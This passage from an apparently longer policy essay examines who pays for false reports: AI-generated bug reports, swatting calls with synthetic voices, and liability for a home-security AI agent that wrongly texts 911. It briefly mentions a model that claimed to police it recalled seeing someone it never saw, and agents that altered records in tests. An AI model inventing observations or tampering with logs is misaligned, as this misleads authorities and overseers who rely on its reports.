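In May 2025 Stenberg began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI, and banning those whose reports were worthless. He compared the flood of bad reports to an attack on the project and said he would charge people for wasting its time if he could. A ban has little effect on someone who can open another account, and the bad reports continued. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It also warned that it would ban and publicly ridicule people who sent rubbish.

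By April the worthless reports had mostly stopped, but Stenberg said that the team now faced a flood of ordinary security reports, many of them really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. Ending the bounty probably drove away some people who were gambling on a payment. But AI models also became much better at finding flaws over the same months, and nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement.

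The maintainers of the Linux operating system never paid for reports and saw the same change. One of them, Willy Tarreau, said that their security list used to get two or three reports a week, then rose to about ten because of AI-written rubbish. In 2026 it reached five to ten a day, and most were correct. The project had to bring in more people to handle them.

So a smaller share of false alarms does not necessarily reduce the receiver's costs. If software became very good at spotting minor crimes, a police force would get no false alarms but would still run out of officers to send.

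Some projects now use reputation to decide who can submit reports. In January 2026 Node.js, which runs much of the web's server software, began to require a minimum score on HackerOne, the platform that handles its reports. Reporters earn the score by submitting valid reports. This is the closest equivalent in software to suspending an alarm permit, and it can likewise block a genuine alarm. A newcomer who has found a serious flaw has no score, so the project needs another way to hear from them.

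#### What a deposit would do

Stenberg has also considered charging a fee to submit a report, perhaps refunded if the report proves genuine. The formula for an alarm user's fine applies to a refundable deposit. If a genuine report earns *B* and a false one loses a deposit *D*, a sender who spends no effort reports whenever the chance that the report is genuine exceeds *D*/(*B* + *D*).

| Bounty | Deposit | Sender reports when the chance of being right is above |
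|---|---|---|
| $1,150 | none | 0% |
| $1,150 | $50 | about 4% |
| $1,150 | $200 | about 15% |
| none | $50 | never, if money is the only motive |

A $50 deposit would stop the reports least likely to be valid while barely affecting an expert who is right half the time. The last row shows the danger of requiring a deposit without offering a bounty. The sender then pays for mistakes and gains nothing from being right, like an alarm company that is fined for false alarms, so the project would hear only from people generous enough to risk their own money.

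A volunteer project that required deposits would also have to collect small payments from strangers in dozens of countries, and refund them. It would have a conflict of interest, since it would keep the money whenever it rejected a report, but it could avoid this by sending lost deposits to a charity. A police tip line would frighten off witnesses if it asked them for deposits, though it might ask for one from a company whose software sends thousands of tips.

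### Hoax callers with synthetic voices

Swatters raise false alarms deliberately, unlike the senders described so far, who were mistaken or careless. They report an invented bomb or shooting so that armed police will rush to someone's address. Diaz writes that they increasingly use AI to create voices and sound effects for these calls, and that the calls are becoming harder to detect.

A computer-generated voice lets a caller hide an accent or an age, and a recording of gunfire in the background can persuade a dispatcher who would otherwise ask more questions. In 2023 the news site Motherboard found an account called Torswats that sold hoax calls in such a voice for as little as $50. Dozens of officers may respond to one call, costing the public many times what the customer paid. A federal court later sentenced a California teenager, whom Wired identified as the person behind the account,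 to four years in prison for more than 375 hoax and threat calls.

Prison can deter a person from making false calls, at least if police can find them, but it doesn't undo the effect of those calls on other callers. A dispatcher who has sent a tactical team to a family's home because of a synthetic voice has reason to doubt the next synthetic voice, which may be a crashed driver's phone playing its recorded message or an AI agent calling for someone who can't speak. Mackie's bushfire survey suggested that people tired of warnings can carry their distrust from one source to another.

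The damage may be smaller for calls that open by saying they are automated. Swatters want to sound like terrified people, so a call that begins by announcing an automatic crash alert doesn't sound much like a hoax. The damage could be greatest for real people who are unusually calm, have a poor line or use a speech device because of a disability. Crash alerts would lose their advantage if swatters started imitating them, which would be easy because the wording never varies. Coordinates sent by the phone network separately from the voice would be harder to fake, and a dispatcher could check them against the spoken message before deciding whom to send.

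## Who would pay for an AI agent's false report, under present law and under proposals

Swatters deliberately deceive the police and can go to prison for it. It is less clear who should pay when an AI agent calls the police by mistake.

Suppose a household pays a home-security company for an agent that watches its cameras and can send messages. The company built the agent on another firm's model. A camera shows a woman lying on the ground in the driveway next door and a man standing over her with a metal bar. The agent texts 911 that he is attacking her. She is actually working under her car, and the man is her brother, holding a wheel wrench. Officers point guns at him and handcuff him, injuring his shoulder.

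The visit costs police $160, the highest estimate for a burglar alarm response. The brother's lost wages and medical bills total $3,000. Another 911 caller waits while the officers make the visit.

### Why nobody has committed a crime

False-reporting offences usually require the sender to know that the report is false. Section 4906 of Pennsylvania's crimes code punishes people who report an incident they know did not happen, or who pretend to have information when they know they have none. California's Penal Code section 148.3, on false emergencies, also requires knowledge. It makes a convicted caller pay the reasonable cost of the response, so a city can use it to bill a hoaxer but not someone who made an honest mistake.

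In the example, nobody at the household, the company or the developer knew about the text before the agent sent it. The law firm Jones Walker summarises an argument by the scholars Gervais and Nay that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent, since they infer it from conduct and attribute employees' knowledge to corporations. This argument could help a prosecutor if the company's staff knew that the agent invented attacks and left it running, but here no employee knew anything that a court could attribute to the company.

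The Philadelphia tip comes closer to a crime. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone, but it had seen nobody. A person who sent that message would probably have committed the Pennsylvania offence of pretending to have information. However, the offence applies to persons, and Anthropic's staff did not learn of the tip until ten weeks later.

### The alarm ordinance doesn't fit

An alarm ordinance looks more promising because cities fine careless alarm users without proving knowledge. The Eleventh Circuit quoted the Sandy Springs definition of a false alarm when it upheld the city's fines on alarm companies. Under that definition, an alarm is false if responders find that no emergency took place "in or on the premises" that would have set off a properly functioning system.

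A camera with an AI agent might count as an alarm system, but the agent thought it saw an attack next door. If "the premises" means the household's property, even a correct report of an attack there would be a false alarm. It is also unclear what "properly functioning" means for an agent that has to judge whether somebody is in danger.

The two verification calls that Georgia law requires wouldn't help either, because the monitoring company only has to contact the alarm site or the user. The household could be out all day and know nothing about the drive next door. The law doesn't require a call to the neighbour, which would settle the question.

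Escalating fines would not cover most of the errors even if the ordinance applied. The companies that sued Sandy Springs said that 20 percent of alarm users caused 80 percent of false alarms, and fines that rise with each repeat work well against such users. But one model may monitor a million homes and make the same kinds of mistake in all of them. Suppose each home has a false report every two years on average, at random, and the city allows each address two free ones a year. Police would get 500,000 false reports a year and could bill for only about 16,000. If the city counted reports by company instead of by address, it could bill for nearly all of them.

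### What the brother would have to prove

American courts generally don't let a city recover the cost of an emergency response from the person whose carelessness caused it, unless a statute allows it. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied that rule against Flagstaff, Arizona, which wanted a railway to pay for the city's response to a derailment. Under this rule, taxpayers pay the $160.

The brother can sue, but he has to show that someone was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the elements of negligence in British law as a duty of care, a breach of it, and a resulting loss, and they are much the same in America. It argues that users are hard to sue because the harm must be foreseeable, and an agent may take hundreds of steps after one instruction. A mistaken call to the police was foreseeable if the household told the agent to call whenever anything looked wrong, but probably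 not if it only asked the agent to watch for parcels.

The household's liability also depends on whether it could see what the agent was doing. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that users' failure to step in shouldn't excuse a developer whose design keeps them from observing the agent's actions. This argument applies well to an agent that texts 911 without showing its owner the message.

Product liability doesn't depend on the household's behaviour. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the three kinds of defect that American law recognises, which are defects in design, manufacturing and warnings. The brother's best claim is probably that the design was defective because the agent should have shown the picture to a person before texting 911. The company would answer that a delay could lead to a death in a real attack, and that the officers, who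 could see the scene for themselves, chose to use handcuffs.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains why such cases are hard. Courts can usually place blame if the user controlled the output or the developer could foresee the harm, but agents make both less likely. The harm seems easier to foresee in this example than in most, because anyone who builds an agent that can text 911 can foresee that it will sometimes do so by mistake.

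The law also protects people who call the police in good faith. California's Civil Code section 47 protects reports to police from most lawsuits unless the sender knew the report was false or made it with reckless disregard for the truth, so a witness who was merely careless is protected. It is unclear whether this protection covers a message written by software. In June 2026 a German court treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own statements and rejected the defence that users could check them, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). If an American court treated an agent's report as the company's own statement, the company could be sued as the caller but could also claim the caller's protection.

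Recklessness might be easier to prove against a company than against a witness to a single event, because the company has a record of every report its agents have sent. If police found nothing after 99 of every 100 reports, and the company knew this but did nothing to improve its checks, a jury might find it reckless. The company could still argue that a one percent chance of saving a woman from a beating justified a police visit.

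Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish whether the developer or the deployer should pay when an agent causes harm. The Trump administration nevertheless prefers existing liability law to new rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with a member of the European Parliament the gaps left by the European Union's withdrawal of its proposed AI Liability Directive. The brother would most likely pay for his own shoulder injury, because the law is unsettled and expert evidence about an AI model can cost far more than $3,000.

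### Making the developer pay

Several writers, including Weil (2026) in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, want AI companies to be held responsible for what their systems do. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 are about hacking, shopping, defective products or catastrophic harm. None appears to deal specifically with mistaken reports to police or fire services, so applying them to the example takes some guesswork.

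The SAFE AI Act comes closest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined it in November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The brother is a third party, but the developer could argue that the action was intended, because the security company meant the agent to contact police, and that only the agent's judgement was wrong. The Act is also about frontier models, and the model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was a small, fast one.

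Other bills would divide the cost differently:

| Proposal | Who would be liable | The brother's case |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer, for unintended actions | Perhaps covered |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer; third parties could sue more easily | Probably covered |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; deployer for misuse or unauthorised changes | Covered if the agent was defective |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developer and operator, for hacking | Not covered |
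| Model product liability bill | Developer, distributor and deployer | Covered if the agent was defective |
| Model strict liability bill | Developer, for catastrophic harm | Not covered |

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act draft, written by Representative Lori Trahan. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) covers the Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. Both model bills come from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

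The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss it from the suit if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This is a weakness in cases like this one, because the home-security company could leave the suit even though it let the agent text 911 without asking anyone. By Calabresi's test, the company could have prevented the mistake at lower cost than the developer, who may not know that the model is watching cameras.

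The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would make the developer and deployer jointly liable, each for a share that reflects its contribution. It would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, looks at how far the agent strayed from its task. An employer generally isn't liable for what an employee does on a private detour, and Yao treats an agent that drifts from its instructions as similar. The household that wanted its parcels watched would be in the employer's position, and the brother would turn to strict product liability. The main evidence would be the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did.

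Several of these proposals could help the brother, but none clearly helps the police. Courts treat the $160 as the ordinary cost of a public service, so a city would need a statute that lets it bill for careless automated reports.

### Finding out who sent the report

Nobody can bill an unknown sender. Cities learned this from crash calls, for which a 911 centre often has only a visitor's phone number. An agent's message may not include even a phone number, and the Philadelphia tip had no name or contact details.

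Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person as a number plate links a car to its driver. One of their examples is an internet phone call that carries the identity of whoever controls the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name from the public and release it when an authorised party needed it.

They also propose a separate ID for each running copy of an agent. If the household's copy kept misreading the neighbour's drive, police could block that copy and still take reports from the rest. A separate channel for agents would help with a larger fault, such as a bad update that made thousands of agents report attacks at once. A 911 centre could then close the agents' channel and keep its ordinary lines open.

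An agent may hand part of its work to other agents, so the one that texts 911 may never have seen the camera footage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging the whole chain, including each message between agents, and deciding in advance who is accountable. A log would also let police verify that alarm companies made their phone calls, which police have long been unable to do. But the company keeps the log, and in some tests agents have altered records.

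Registering AI agents would put the names of the responsible parties on file before a false report occurs, as an alarm permit does. The nearest example is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. The discussion draft would create a registry at the Federal Trade Commission and impose duties of loyalty to the user, according to *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act* (Nair, 2026). But the bill Warner introduced in July focuses on agents that shop and do similar tasks for consumers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and a duty of loyalty to the user does not extend to a neighbor the agent falsely reports.

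*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace an agent to its session and account without registering every agent. The method uses canaries, pieces of planted content that an AI vendor can later recognise in its own records. If the Philadelphia police tip form had included a canary, and someone had read the spam folder, police could have asked vendors to find the sender instead of waiting for Anthropic to come forward. The method works for models that a vendor hosts, but not for a model run on a home computer. A text to 911 would also be harder to trace, because the dispatcher would have to send a canary back.

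According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), these schemes were at an early stage in late 2025, and nobody knew whether they would work at scale or resist tampering. Chan and colleagues also warn that losing anonymity could hinder whistleblowing. A woman whose violent husband owns the household account might not want her agent's message to carry his name.

A city could answer reports from unidentified agents last without banning those agents. Companies would then have a reason to identify their agents, but a true report from an unidentified one would have to wait, as the Sacramento restaurant's alarm did after its permit expired.

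### Would a charge work?

Once police know who sent a false report, they could charge a fee for it, as they do for false alarms. Such a fee works only under certain conditions, and an AI agent changes most of them.

| Condition for a charge to work | Alarm record | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver can identify the sender | Met where cities require permits | Not met without an ID or tracing |
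| The same sender errs repeatedly | Met: a few users cause most false alarms | Met for companies, often not for households |
| The sender can check first | Met: two phone calls cut requests by 25 to 40 percent | Met more fully: it can study video and ask questions |
| The sender gains from true reports | Met for owners, weakly for companies | Mostly not met when it reports on strangers |
| People agree on what was false | Roughly met | Often not met, because it can report on any subject |

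The last condition matters because, if the woman on the drive says that nothing is wrong, she might be telling the truth or she might be afraid of the man beside her. An ordinance that counts every unconfirmed report as false would charge for some true reports of domestic violence.

The fourth condition is the most serious obstacle. A burglar alarm protects the person who pays for it, while an agent that reports an attack next door protects someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting police to a real attack is worth $100,000 to the public but only $50 to the sender, who wants the neighbour to be safe and expects no other gain. If a response costs $160, sending police is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack is above 0.16 percent. With a $160 fine for each false report, the sender reports only when the chance is above 76 percent, so police would lose almost all the reports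 they would want.

A refundable deposit has the same effect, because the sender loses it when the report is false. Apart from Stenberg's idea for software bugs, nobody seems to have developed a proposal for deposits on AI agents' reports. Collecting deposits from companies would be practical, since a company could keep a balance with the city, but that wouldn't change the 76 percent.

The result changes if the agent can settle the matter for five cents, by studying more footage or phoning the neighbour. Checking is then worth it to the sender whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1 percent, which is below the level at which police would want to come. A $160 fine then stops nearly all the waste and deters almost no warranted reports. This holds only if the check is cheap and reliable, and a company trying to avoid a fine would be tempted to trust a check that dismisses too many alarms.

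It may be safer to charge for a false report only when the agent skipped a required check. Logs that an outside auditor can inspect would make that rule easier to enforce than it has been for alarm companies' phone calls. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a related approach, giving companies immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. For police reports, a city could require the audit to include real emergencies that the agent detected but didn't report. Otherwise, the immunity would reward companies whose agents don't report emergencies.

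Insurance could spread whatever cost the law assigns. If insured homes averaged one false report every two years and police billed $160 for each, cover would cost about $80 a home per year before the insurer's expenses. Insurers would charge less for agents that make fewer false reports, so buyers could compare agents by premium. But Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that insurers find agents hard to price because it is unclear what counts as foreseeable and who caused the harm. There is also nothing to insure unless the law imposes a fine or makes someone liable.

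### The case for charging nothing

Cities don't bill a person who calls 911 in good faith and turns out to be wrong, because they don't want to discourage calls. The same argument applies to an AI agent if a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted visit, the sender gains little from reporting, and police can dismiss bad reports with little effort.

The third is more plausible for an AI agent than for a burglar alarm, because the agent can send its footage with the report. In the example, a dispatcher who looked at the footage for ten seconds might have noticed the car and the wrench. At $50 an hour, those ten seconds cost about 14 cents. If agents in 10 million homes each sent four false reports a year, dispatchers would need about 111,000 hours to check them, at a cost of $5.6 million. Sending officers to every one would cost $6.4 billion.

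The calculation fails if the pictures are unclear or if hoaxers send fake footage. Free reporting also gives companies no reason to limit the number of reports, and a dispatcher who has too many pictures to review may stop looking carefully.

A city could also charge companies for overstating the likelihood of danger across a year's reports, instead of charging for each false one. The agent would state how likely the danger was in each report, and the city would compare those figures with what officers found. If a company sent 10,000 reports marked 10 percent likely and about 1,000 were real, it would owe nothing, though 9,000 were false. If only 100 were real, it would pay for some of the excess false reports. A company could avoid the charge by marking every report 1 percent likely, but dispatchers would then answer its reports last. Companies and the city would still argue over unconfirmed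 reports, and the city would need enough reports from each company to tell bad luck from exaggeration.
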